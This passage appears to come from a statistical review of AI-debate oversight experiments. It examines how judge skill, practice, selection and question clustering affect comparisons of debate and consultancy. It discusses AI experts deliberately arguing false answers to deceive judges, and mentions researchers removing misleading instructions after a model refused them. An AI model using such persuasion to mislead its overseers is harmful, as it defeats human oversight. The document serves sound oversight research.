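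An ICC of 0.024 is small. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives 0 to 0.20 as the range for most ICCs in practice. But the New York estimates imply much larger ICCs in consultancy and with AI experts. The table uses the model's total judge variance in each setting and assumes that all 19 judges shared the work evenly. The shortcut above is inaccurate when the variance is large, so the last three ICCs come from averaging over the full normal distribution of judges.

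| Setting | Judge variance (log-odds) | ICC (right or wrong) | Sessions per judge | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.2 | 0.024 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Human consultancy | 0.5 | 0.09 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| AI debate | 0.8 | 0.12 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| AI consultancy | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Having four sessions per judge in AI consultancy may therefore reduce precision more than having eight in human debate. Having so few sessions per judge may also have inflated the variance estimates. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), a study of how experts rate published research, found that the estimated variance between judges fell when it excluded judges with only one rating and papers with only one judge.

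Uneven workloads increase the design effect. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version for this case:

design effect = 1 + [(CV² + 1) × average sessions per judge − 1] × ICC

Here CV is the standard deviation of the judges' session counts divided by their average. If three judges complete 80, 10 and 10 sessions, the design effect at an ICC of 0.024 is 2.6, compared with 1.8 if they split the 100 sessions equally.

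The design effect is small when each judge completes only a few sessions. Participants in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, so at the same ICC the design effects would be only 1.1 and 1.2.

### What cancels when every judge serves under both protocols

These design effects apply to the accuracy of one protocol, or to a comparison between protocols that use separate judges. If each judge completes equal numbers of debates and consultancies, a generally strong judge raises both scores, and her strength cancels out when the scores are subtracted.

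Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, work this out for medical trials in which each hospital unit uses one treatment for a period and then the other. With judges in place of hospital units, their factor becomes:

design effect for the difference = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ − *m*η

Here *m* is the number of sessions a judge has under each protocol, ρ is the correlation between two of her sessions under the same protocol, and η is the correlation between two under different protocols. With 50 sessions per protocol and ρ at 0.024, the factor is 2.2 if skill under one protocol is unrelated to skill under the other (η = 0). It falls to 1.6 if η is half of ρ, and to just under 1 if η equals ρ.

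The size a study needs can depend heavily on η, which researchers seldom know in advance. In one worked example by Arnup and colleagues, lowering η from 0.032 to 0.010 raises the number of intensive care units needed from 27 to 77.

The variation in how much each judge gains from one protocol over the other doesn't cancel. In the New York model, the log-odds gap between human debate and human consultancy has a standard deviation of 0.55 across judges. That alone gives the average gap a standard error of about 0.25 with five judges and about 0.13 with 19, no matter how many sessions they complete.

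The effects of practice don't cancel out either if judges use the protocols in a fixed order. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a set of guidelines for medical researchers, recommends reporting the order of treatments and considering whether the effects of one could carry over into the next. Assigning the protocol at random for each session avoids a systematic difference in experience, though practice under one protocol may still affect performance under the other. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls such designs interleaved and distinguishes them from crossovers, in which each participant follows a set sequence.

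Having the same judges do both debates and consultancies helps cancel out the effect of judge skill only when comparing the two protocols. An accuracy figure for one protocol, such as "judges reach 84% with debate", still depends on how skilled those judges were.

### The New York study without its two best judges

The top two judges in the New York study judged 36 of the 154 human debates and made no mistakes. The other judges were right in 94 of their 118 debates, so excluding the top two lowers debate accuracy from 84% (130 of 154) to just under 80%. Compared with the unchanged 74% for consultancy, the gap shrinks from about 10 points to 6, and the p-value of the simple test rises from 0.04 to about 0.3.

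That comparison is unfair to debate, because it takes the two best judges out of one protocol and leaves them in the other. Their consultancies have to go too, and the result then depends on how well they did there. Suppose they judged 12 of the 96 consultancies:

| Their right answers in 12 consultancies | Everyone else's consultancy accuracy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70% | 9 points |
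| 9 | 74% | 6 points |
| 6 | 77% | 2 points |

Removing the two judges would eliminate most of the gap if they were outstanding only in debates, but would hardly change it if they were outstanding at everything. Readers could check which is true using the data that Michael and colleagues deposited.

Even with both sets of sessions removed, the recalculation would be a sensitivity check, not a corrected estimate. It excludes the two judges because of their perfect records, which are partly luck. If they split the 36 debates evenly, each got 18 out of 18, which a judge with a true accuracy of 86% would do about 7% of the time. Combining such a record with the New York model's estimates puts a judge's most likely true accuracy at about 90%. The recalculation also removes the luckiest judges but keeps the unlucky ones, so the remaining figure of just under 80% is probably too low for a typical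 judge. The check does show that the 84% depends noticeably on two people.

### Leaving out or resampling whole judges

Leave-one-judge-out analysis is a similar check that doesn't require choosing a judge in advance. The researcher removes all of one judge's sessions, under every protocol, and recalculates the result, then puts them back and does the same for the next judge. The three judges in the earlier example got 72 of 80, 7 of 10 and 6 of 10 sessions right, for a pooled accuracy of 85%. Accuracy is 88% without the third judge, 87% without the second and 65% without the first, which shows that the first judge accounts for most of the result.

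*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), which compares flat and hierarchical teams of AI agents, includes tables of this kind for a panel of five AI judges. All five scored the same reports, so leaving one out still left every report with four scores. But in an oversight study, removing a judge may also remove that judge's questions, and part of the change in the result may come from losing easy or hard questions.

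The spread of the leave-one-out results also gives a standard error, known as the cluster jackknife standard error. With *J* judges, it is the square root of (*J* − 1)/*J* times the sum of the squared distances of the *J* results from their average. For the three judges above, it is about 15 points, compared with 3.6 if the 100 sessions are treated as independent. Even the 15 is unreliable with only three judges, but the 3.6 is plainly far too small for a claim about judges in general.

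*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) tested the method on an economics problem, estimating the effect of a policy that only some groups adopt. With few groups, the jackknife was much more reliable than two common alternatives, though it could still produce too many false positives when very few groups had adopted the policy. The same risk arises in an oversight study when only two or three of the judges worked under a protocol.

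Another method, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole judges. From a panel of 19, the researcher draws 19 names at random with replacement, so some judges appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a judge is drawn, the researcher includes all of that judge's sessions under both protocols. The researcher calculates the gap, repeats the draw several thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. Any two given judges are both missing from about 12% of the draws, so the interval allows for panels without the top two judges as well as panels that count them several times.

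Resampling single sessions instead would treat them as independent and again make the results look more precise than they are. The same problem arises with any group whose members influence one another. Carro and colleagues used whole rooms as the units in their significance tests when several people deliberated together.

Resampling judges works badly when few of them served under one of the protocols. If only three of the 19 had judged any consultancies, about 4% of the draws would contain no consultancies. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) warns that discarding such draws can bias the estimated uncertainty. Neither leaving judges out nor resampling them can correct for the order in which they used the protocols, because the timing of their sessions stays the same.

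### When practised judges are the right ones to measure

Researchers may want a few practised judges to influence the results. An AI company that intends to employ full-time judges has little interest in how accurate beginners are. If researchers dropped the best judges from the data, they would be answering the wrong question for such a company. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* separates three questions: how well people judge by default, whether researchers can identify the good judges, and whether training makes people better at judging.

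For future judging, Michael and colleagues propose recruiting skilled people without expertise in the subject, giving them calibration training and continuous feedback, and using their decisions to train an AI judge. These judges would be practised, so the 84% scored by experienced debaters is more relevant to the plan than what a random member of the public would score.

The reply is a good reason to measure practised judges under both protocols, but not to compare veterans' debates with novices' consultancies. It also requires a way of choosing the panel that would work in real use. The New York judges learned from feedback that, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, a deployed system may not be able to provide. Identifying the top two also required the answer key. A company could select judges on questions with known answers and then give them questions whose answers are unknown, but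 this works only if skill carries over from one to the other.

A study can avoid rewarding luck by selecting judges on one set of sessions and reporting their accuracy on later ones. It might treat each judge's first 20 sessions as a trial, keep the judges who get at least 17 right, and report only their sessions after that. A judge who was lucky in the trial would then fall back to her usual accuracy in the reported sessions.

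## A trained and filtered panel: the 2024 persuasive-debater study and its returning judges

Researchers can also select judges without an answer key. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues kept recruits who tended to agree with the others and explained their decisions well. They then spread these judges evenly across the protocols so that no protocol could benefit from having better judges. The study compares debate with consultancy more cleanly than the New York study does, but it relies on a small panel whose members had each judged about 160 sessions before the test began.

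The questions came from QuALITY, as in the New York study, and the experts were AI models with access to the story. In the test, the expert was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive draft.

The study used four protocols, a static and an interactive version of both debate and consultancy. In interactive sessions, the judge could question the experts between rounds. In static sessions, the judge read a finished transcript, and in static consultancies another copy of GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant. Every session lasted three rounds, so judges couldn't stop too early, as some had in New York.

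### From 30 recruits to 21 judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each recruit answered 24 easy training questions about magazine articles, six under each protocol, and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, each recruit answered 24 filtering questions from the same hard science-fiction set as the test, and was not shown the right answers.

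The researchers then dropped everyone who was in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus or whose explanations they rated as low quality. That left 21 of the 30 people. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight, so the researchers can have dropped only one or two people for their explanations alone.

They ignored accuracy at this stage to avoid relying on an answer key for the hard questions. When they later ranked the workers by accuracy, the order was much the same as it had been for agreement. But agreement can stand in for accuracy only if most of the judges are usually right. When most judges get a question wrong, someone who gets it right looks like a poor judge, so a panel chosen this way may share blind spots.

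The test used later questions, which avoids rewarding judges for luck in the filtering week.

The 21 judges also had calibration training, to help them give probabilities that matched how often they were right. During the training week, the website showed them a score designed to reward good calibration, but many judges concluded they could maximise it by always being as confident as possible. The researchers removed the score and had everyone spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

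### How experienced the panel was

The researchers then spent five weeks trying out different debaters, prompts and word limits on seven batches of questions. In the test that followed, each judge had 47 questions over four weeks. To limit learning, the researchers did not show judges the right answers after the training week.

| Phase | Questions offered to each judge | Judgments | Average per judge |
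|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 24 | 720 if all 30 finished | 24 |
| Filtering | 24 | 720 if all 30 finished | 24 |
| Iteration | 144 | 2,362 | 112 |
| Test | 47 | 953 | 45 |
| Questions with no help | 24 | 480 | 23 |
| Weaker AI experts | 32 | 519 | 25 |

The average judge had therefore completed 160 sessions (24 + 24 + 112) before starting the test. In New York, an even split of all 413 sessions would have given each judge about 22 by the end of the study.

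Judges must have completed different numbers of sessions, since the second and third iteration batches averaged only about ten judgments per question. A judge who completed every batch would have done 192 sessions before the test.

Experience also differed by protocol. Five of the seven iteration batches had only static sessions, and one of those five had only debates. If the researchers otherwise divided each batch evenly between the protocols it included, the average judge started the test with about 88 debates and 72 consultancies, a small difference after so much practice. Of those sessions, however, about 112 were static and only 49 were interactive. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy in static and interactive debates and concluded that interaction did not help, but the judges' greater practice with static sessions could have hidden a modest benefit from interaction.

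The study has 6,476 judgments in total, but its main comparison, the test of debate against consultancy, uses only 953. The ten batches that Khan and colleagues describe, including that test, add up to 4,314. Training and filtering would account for another 1,440, which leaves about 720 that they don't itemise.

### How the Latin square balances judges and protocols

A Latin square is a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. Khan and colleagues used this idea to decide which judge would answer which question under which protocol. A simple way to build such a square is as follows:

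1. Give the first judge the four protocols in order, one for each of four questions.
2. For the next judge, move the first protocol to the end of the list, so that every question gets a different protocol from before.
3. Do the same for the third and fourth judges, then start again with the next group of judges.
4. Shuffle the order in which each judge sees the questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
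|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy |
| Judge B | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate |
| Judge C | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy |
| Judge D | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate |

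Suppose judge A is 20 percentage points more likely to be right than the others under any protocol. She provides one of the four judgments for each protocol, so she raises every protocol's average by 5 points and leaves the differences unchanged, whereas an uneven mix of judges can create a false gap. An easy question also appears once under each protocol, so its effect cancels out in the same way.

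The random question order spreads the effect of practice during the test across all four protocols, because judges saw each of them throughout the four weeks. In the New York study, by contrast, consultancy came last.

The balance was only approximate because neither 47 questions nor 21 judges can be divided equally among four protocols, and the judges completed 953 of 987 possible sessions. Each question received four to eight judgments per protocol, and each judge had roughly equal numbers of sessions under each protocol.

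Khan and colleagues also generated a new transcript for each session, so two judges with the same question and protocol read different arguments. One unusually bad debate could therefore mislead only one judge, but some judges may have looked better simply because they got clearer transcripts.

### Test results

Judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of the 953 test sessions (12% of debates and 22% of consultancies). The New York study found the same 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy, but its judges did no better in debates than in consultancies when the experts were AIs. Khan and colleagues used a newer model optimised for persuasion, and their filtered panel had far more practice. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether the better experts or the better judges made debate useful.

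Khan and colleagues read every session that a judge got wrong and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one per session. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, their questioning had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, while the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in only 25%. Mistakes in debates were therefore due more to the debaters than to the judge, which may partly explain why judges' scores varied less in debates.

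Pooling judgments on the same question raised accuracy in debates from 88% for single judges to as much as 98% with six votes, so most mistakes can't have come from questions that fooled nearly everyone. Khan and colleagues did not determine whether pooling cancelled out judges' own mistakes or the effects of weak arguments in particular transcripts. They could separate the two by giving several judges the same transcript.

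### How much the judges differed

Judges' accuracy varied more in consultancy than in debate because of the sessions with dishonest consultants. With honest consultants, it varied about as much as in debate.

To compare judges in consultancy, Khan and colleagues first had to deal with unequal numbers of honest consultants. The website chose the consultant's side at random in each session, so some judges met more honest consultants than others. Suppose two equally skilled judges are right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 65% with dishonest ones:

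| | Honest consultants | Dishonest consultants | Expected raw accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 15 | 8 | 81% | 77.5% |
| Second judge | 8 | 15 | 74% | 77.5% |

The 7-point difference in the raw figures doesn't reflect a difference in skill. With 23 consultancies per judge, about one judge in five would get a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8. The gap is larger for a judge who believes every consultant, who would score 65% with the first mix and 35% with the second. Khan and colleagues therefore calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two rates, which gives this judge 50% with either mix.

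Giving every judge equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants would have avoided the imbalance, but a judge who had agreed with the first several consultants would then have had reason to distrust the rest.

Averaging the two rates still leaves some chance variation, and consultancy scores have more of it than debate scores. Each judge had about 23 debates in the test but only about 11 consultancies with a dishonest consultant. If all 21 judges were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in their debate scores. The standard deviation would be about 14 points for consultancies with a dishonest consultant, at the 65% accuracy assumed above, and about 8 for the combined consultancy score.

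Khan and colleagues compare the spread of judges' raw scores, which reflect luck as well as skill, so they overstate how much more judges differ in skill when the consultant is dishonest. The New York model tries to separate skill from luck, and its results also suggest that skill varies more with dishonest consultants, but it had few sessions per judge. I think the pattern is probably real, though neither study measures its size well.

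### Repeated judgments in the significance tests

Khan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for debate against consultancy in static sessions and 0.048 in interactive sessions. They don't name the test or mention grouping sessions by judge. With about 238 sessions per protocol, a test that treated every session as independent would give these p-values if the gaps were about 11 and 7 points. Those gaps are close to the overall gap of 10 points, so the researchers may well have used such a test.

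Treating judgments as independent is easier to justify when each person judges only once. Carro and colleagues used standard tests for deliberation rooms with one human judge, because no two people in the data had influenced each other. But in Khan and colleagues' study, each judge contributed about 11 judgments to each protocol.

The effect on the p-values depends on how much a judge's skill carries over between protocols. The table uses the crossover formula from the previous section, assuming that the published tests did not account for judges and that two sessions by the same judge under the same protocol have a correlation of 0.05.

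| Correlation between a judge's sessions under different protocols | Design effect | Static p-value | Interactive p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (skill carries over fully) | 0.95 | 0.0007 | 0.04 |
| 0.025 | 1.23 | 0.003 | 0.075 |
| 0 (skill does not carry over) | 1.52 | 0.008 | 0.11 |

The static result holds in every case. The interactive result is weak by itself, but combining the static and interactive sessions gives strong evidence for debate, with a p-value of about 0.004 even if no skill carries over.

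A more direct test would subtract each judge's accuracy in consultancy from their accuracy in debate and check whether the 21 differences average more than zero. The study's public code repository, ucl-dark's *LLM Debate*, includes debates from the human trial, so other researchers could run this test if the files identify the judges.

### What the panel can't show about novices and practice

The study gives good evidence that debate beats consultancy for a selected, practised panel judging this kind of question, but it doesn't measure how accurate novices are. The filtering week came closest, because all 30 recruits judged hard questions under all four protocols after only 24 training sessions. Khan and colleagues don't report the recruits' accuracy under each protocol that week, so readers can't tell how much the filter raised accuracy or whether debate also helped the nine people who left.

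The study can't measure the effect of practice either, because every batch had new questions and the researchers kept changing the AI models, prompts and word limits. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across the experiments that Khan and colleagues compare, and debate beat consultancy in each experiment that included both. But judges could have improved while the questions became harder, or stayed the same while better debaters made their task easier.

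Khan and colleagues say their results with people and several AI judges indicate that debate is "robust to variation in judge skill". The human results add little support, because the researchers had removed the recruits who agreed least with the others. Among the AI judges, stronger models were more accurate in debates, so any robustness is in debate's advantage over consultancy, not in the judges' accuracy.

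### Five judges return for two coding pilots

Five workers from the study later served as judges in two pilots at New York University, described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. The researchers wanted to test debate when the experts had a skill the judge lacked, instead of access to a text the judge couldn't see. The judges, none of whom could program, saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right. They could question the AI experts and search the web.

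Each pilot had four questions, and each judge completed two debates and two consultancies.

| Pilot | Questions | AI experts | Debates judged correctly | Consultancies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Easier | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second | Harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Together, the judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies, which is almost no evidence about which protocol is better. If the protocols were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates were on the same question, so the 20 debates provide less evidence than 20 independent debates would.

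The researchers were more concerned that consultancy accuracy was so high. They wanted a setting in which a dishonest AI could exploit a person's ignorance, but these consultants almost never succeeded. They concluded that the setting wasn't valid and dropped the project in that form, mainly blaming the models' inability to argue well for wrong answers.

The transcripts support this explanation. One consultant defended a wrong output by appealing to the code's "metaphorical" meaning, and another claimed that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when the prompt suggested misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove those instructions. In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, but only about 66% when the consultant argued for it. The New York judges had also found GPT-4 easier to judge when it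 was lying.

The judges' experience may have contributed too. If these five did an average share of the earlier work, each had already judged about 230 debates and consultancies. The researchers note that the judges needed little new instruction. One judge became suspicious when a consultant gave only vague answers to repeated requests for evidence, and another concluded that a consultant was lying because it wouldn't explain what ruled out the other answer. Experienced judges might be more likely than newcomers to press for an explanation instead of accepting a confident claim.

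Some of the questions may also have been easy enough to answer without much help. One judge reported working through the code step by step and reaching the answer alone.

Unconvincing lies, practised judges and easy questions could all have raised accuracy, and the pilots can't separate these explanations because every judge came from the same panel. The researchers could have tested the role of experience with little extra work by showing the saved consultancy transcripts to people who had never judged before. If the newcomers also caught nearly every dishonest consultant, that would support the explanation that the models lied poorly. If many newcomers were fooled, the setting might still have been useful for studying less experienced judges.

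Experience from one task can also leave judges with habits that don't suit the next. In a survey during the earlier study, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations, which the website had checked against the story. The coding task had no such quotations, and searching the web was the main way to check a claim independently. The judges averaged only one or two searches per session, and some searched for the name of a single variable, which could not have helped. A commenter on the postmortem was puzzled by this and asked how the researchers had selected the judges.

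Reusing judges also makes two studies less independent than they appear. If the same five people do well in both, the second result is partly a repeat measurement of those people. They bring their earlier experience to the new study, so a judge's first coding consultancy might be her hundredth consultancy overall. If an analysis counted only sessions within the pilots, all five judges would appear to be novices.

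## Studies that used many new judges

The simplest way to keep earlier sessions from affecting a result is to recruit judges who have had none. Three studies came close. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, with several sessions each. Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate or consultancy about a little-known technology. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 369 people one debate about a detective story. All three studies used AI systems as the experts and recruited judges through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

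| | COVID-19 study | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 448 debates, 448 consultancies | 507 in five experiments, including 92 debates and 80 consultancies | 369 debates |
| Sessions per judge | 6.6 consultancies, then 8.8 debates for 51 of the 68 | 1 | 1, after a practice debate |
| First answer before the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selection | 68 chosen from 650 people surveyed | 507 responses kept from about 690 people | 369 kept from 400 |

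Studies that use new judges still select who takes part. Liu and colleagues admitted only people with a 100% approval rate on Prolific and later excluded 29 for reading faster than 400 words per minute.

### Belief groups in the COVID-19 study

The COVID-19 researchers wanted judges with strong prior beliefs, so they recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. In each session, the judge called a claim true or false, went through three rounds with one or two AI experts, and then judged the claim again.

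| Judges' prior belief | Protocol | Sessions | First answer right | Final answer right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |

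Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges (p < 0.01), but only 4.7 points higher for sceptics (p = 0.2). It is tempting to conclude that debate mainly helps people with mainstream beliefs. To test that, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model to both protocols together:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + belief group + protocol + (belief group × protocol) + familiarity with AI + judge deviation

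The interaction term allows the benefit of debate to differ between the two belief groups. Debate improved the odds of a right answer an estimated 1.55 times as much for mainstream judges as for sceptics, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13), so the data are compatible with equal benefits for both groups.

The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so a judge's general beliefs about COVID-19 did little to predict whether she knew if a specific claim was true. The groups differed more in how they responded to the consultant. Totalling the published counts shows that mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 78% of sessions and sceptics in 67%. When the consultant was defending the wrong answer, mainstream judges were right 29% of the time and sceptics 47%.

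Recchia and colleagues distinguish confirmation bias, favouring whatever supports one's existing beliefs, from automation bias, assuming that a machine is right. The mainstream judges' losses in consultancy look more like automation bias. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, mainstream judges switched 66% of the time and sceptics 52%. Researchers who group judges by prior belief may therefore be measuring how much people trust an AI.

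### Selection and order in the COVID-19 study

The researchers included participant as a random effect in this model and in two others that covered one protocol each. The combined model has no term for the claim or for the number of earlier sessions. Each of the 121 claims came up about seven times on average. The researchers don't report the combined model's estimate of the protocol effect, and the headline gap of 10 points is a difference between raw percentages.

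The paper gives the average number of sessions per person but not the spread. But each participant received at most 15 claims, so no judge can have supplied more than about 3% of the sessions under either protocol. In the New York study, by contrast, two people judged 23% of the human debates. If the intracluster correlation were 0.024, as in the New York debates, even the most uneven split possible under the 15-claim limit would raise the design effect for debate only from 1.2 to 1.3.

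A bigger problem is that all 68 judges did their consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with more practice. If everyone did an average share of the work, a judge had completed about ten sessions before a typical debate, but about three before a typical consultancy.

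The effect of selection is probably modest. If the 17 people who left were 10 points less accurate than the 51 who stayed, and everyone judged the same number of consultancies, excluding the 17 would raise consultancy accuracy from 60% to 62.5%. Selection would then explain a quarter of the gap. Comparing the 51 judges' accuracy in debates with their accuracy in consultancies would test this directly. The researchers have published their data and code, so others could make this comparison if the files identify the judges.

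Practice is harder to rule out within this study, but its order of protocols can be compared with that of other studies. General practice would have inflated debate's advantage here, where debate came last, and reduced it in the New York study, where consultancy came last. The gap was about 10 points in both studies, and also in the trained panel of 21, whose members alternated between protocols. If general practice mattered a great deal, the three gaps should have differed, unless differences in judges, questions and experts happened to offset its effect.

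### What a first answer controls for

A judge's first answer shows whether she leans towards the truth on that question. Comparing it with her final answer removes much of the effect of prior knowledge, and of questions that mislead nearly everyone at first. But the first answer does not measure how carefully she reads an argument or how easily a confident expert sways her, which are closer to judge skill. In the COVID-19 study, first answers were right 63.2% of the time in debates and 61.4% in consultancies. The debate judges therefore knew slightly more about their claims than the consultancy judges did, but they could still have been much better at weighing evidence.

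Asking for a first answer may also change the final one, because people can feel committed to what they have just said. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step.

Carro and colleagues measured belief at two levels. Judges first chose between two general statements, such as that someone had built a supersonic aircraft or that no one had. They then answered a specific question about the same topic, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered the question again. Different people judged under each protocol, and the two groups' beliefs differed at the start.

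| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% | −10 points |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% | +9 points |
| Change | +16.3 points | −2.5 points | +19 points |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), while the small decline with consultancy was not. Carro and colleagues don't report a test of the difference between the protocols for human judges, and comparing the two significance results doesn't replace one. Simple tests on their counts give a p-value of about 0.24 for the difference in final accuracy and about 0.03 for the difference in how much accuracy changed. Statisticians call this kind of disagreement Lord's paradox.

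Comparing final accuracy ignores the debate group's worse start, but comparing changes in accuracy favours that group because it had more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose. The starting gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Most of it came from people with a false general belief, who got 20% of their first answers right in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group.

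A fairer comparison separates judges who started right from those who started wrong. The published percentages for both studies can be turned back into counts:

| Study and protocol | Kept a right first answer | Corrected a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 34 of 38 (89%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 23 of 41 (56%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| COVID-19 study, debate | 240 of 283 (85%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
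| COVID-19 study, consultancy | 190 of 275 (69%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

In both studies, debate's advantage over consultancy came entirely from judges who started with the right answer. Judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it about as often with consultancy as with debate, but many more judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one with consultancy. If half the judges in each of Carro and colleagues' groups had started right, these rates would give a final accuracy of 62% with debate and 49% with consultancy. That gap of about 14 points is between the 9-point and 19-point gaps, and its p-value is about 0.05.

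The advantage of debate should therefore depend on how much the judges already know. If the rates from the COVID-19 study held for other panels, debate would beat consultancy by about 4 points when 30% of first answers were right, and by about 14 points when 90% were. The rates may well change with the panel, since people are probably harder to argue out of a wrong answer when 70% of them start with it. Even so, researchers should be wary of assuming that a gap between protocols will be the same for judges whose first answers are more or less accurate.

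Carro and colleagues also kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly even, by randomly removing responses from the larger group where necessary. This makes it easier to see people change their minds in both directions, but the resulting 57.6% applies to an evenly split population, which may not exist. After debate, people with a true general belief finished at 70.2% and people with a false one at 44.4%. If 70% of the target population held the true belief, the same results would give about 62%.

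### Self-reported experience in the detective-story study

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater can win over judges through style. In each debate about one of four mysteries, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they slanted one side's arguments in one of four ways: tying everything back to the opening facts, adding words, using fallacies, or using jargon. They slanted the true side as often as the false one, so they could separate the effect of style from that of the truth.

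When the first speaker's arguments were slanted, 67% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 50% when the second speaker's arguments were slanted. The reported shift of 8.6 points towards the slanted side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) is half of that difference. The researchers had kept only slanted debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the slanted side and none away from it, so the shift applies to slants already known to work on at least one AI judge. In the 72 debates without a slant, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker. Slanting therefore helped only the second speaker relative to those debates, though 72 judges are too few to put much weight on that comparison.

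Before the session, judges rated their experience judging debates, their experience debating, and their familiarity with detective puzzles. After the verdict, they rated their familiarity with biases in argument. None of these ratings predicted higher accuracy. Judges who knew detective puzzles well were right 42% of the time, against 58% of the time for those who didn't (p = 0.048), but with so many comparisons, one borderline result in an unexpected direction is weak evidence. Judges with moderate judging experience seemed to follow the slant more often than those with very little or a great deal (p = 0.077), but this result is at most a reason to test the pattern again.

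These results say little about judge experience in the sense of completed sessions, for several reasons:

- A rating of 5 out of 7 could mean three school debates to one person and thirty tournaments to another.
- The experience was of other tasks. Someone who has scored school debates for style may have learned habits that hurt when the aim is to find the culprit.
- People who have judged many debates differ from people who haven't in education, interests and much else. A count of sessions rises within the same person, so researchers can compare her tenth session with her first.

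Imprecise ratings also make real differences look smaller. If experienced judges were 10 points more accurate, but 30% of the people in each half of the sample belonged in the other half, the measured difference would be only 4 points. With 369 judges split in two, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is about 10 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a 4-point difference.

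The judges were also right only about 52% of the time overall, which is close to guessing. If the transcripts gave them too little information, even a very skilled judge could not have done noticeably better than the others.

The COVID-19 model is similarly limited because its experience variable is a rating of people's familiarity with AI tools such as ChatGPT, and this rating cannot replace a count of the sessions they had judged.

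### Many judges, few questions

Recruiting hundreds of judges doesn't make up for having few questions. In the detective study, accuracy among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed ranged from 29% for one story to 72% for another. The design effect formula applies to stories as well as judges. With about 92 judges per story and an intracluster correlation of roughly 0.13, estimated from those accuracies, the design effect is about 13. For estimating accuracy on a new story, 369 verdicts would then be equivalent to about 30 independent ones. An estimate from four stories is very rough, but most of the uncertainty clearly comes from the stories.

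This problem matters much less for the estimate of the slant's effect, because each story appeared with slants on both sides. It matters more for Liu and colleagues' finding about speaking order. They report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The difference could be due to speaking order, or the stories where the true side spoke first could have been easier.

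### What one session per judge can identify

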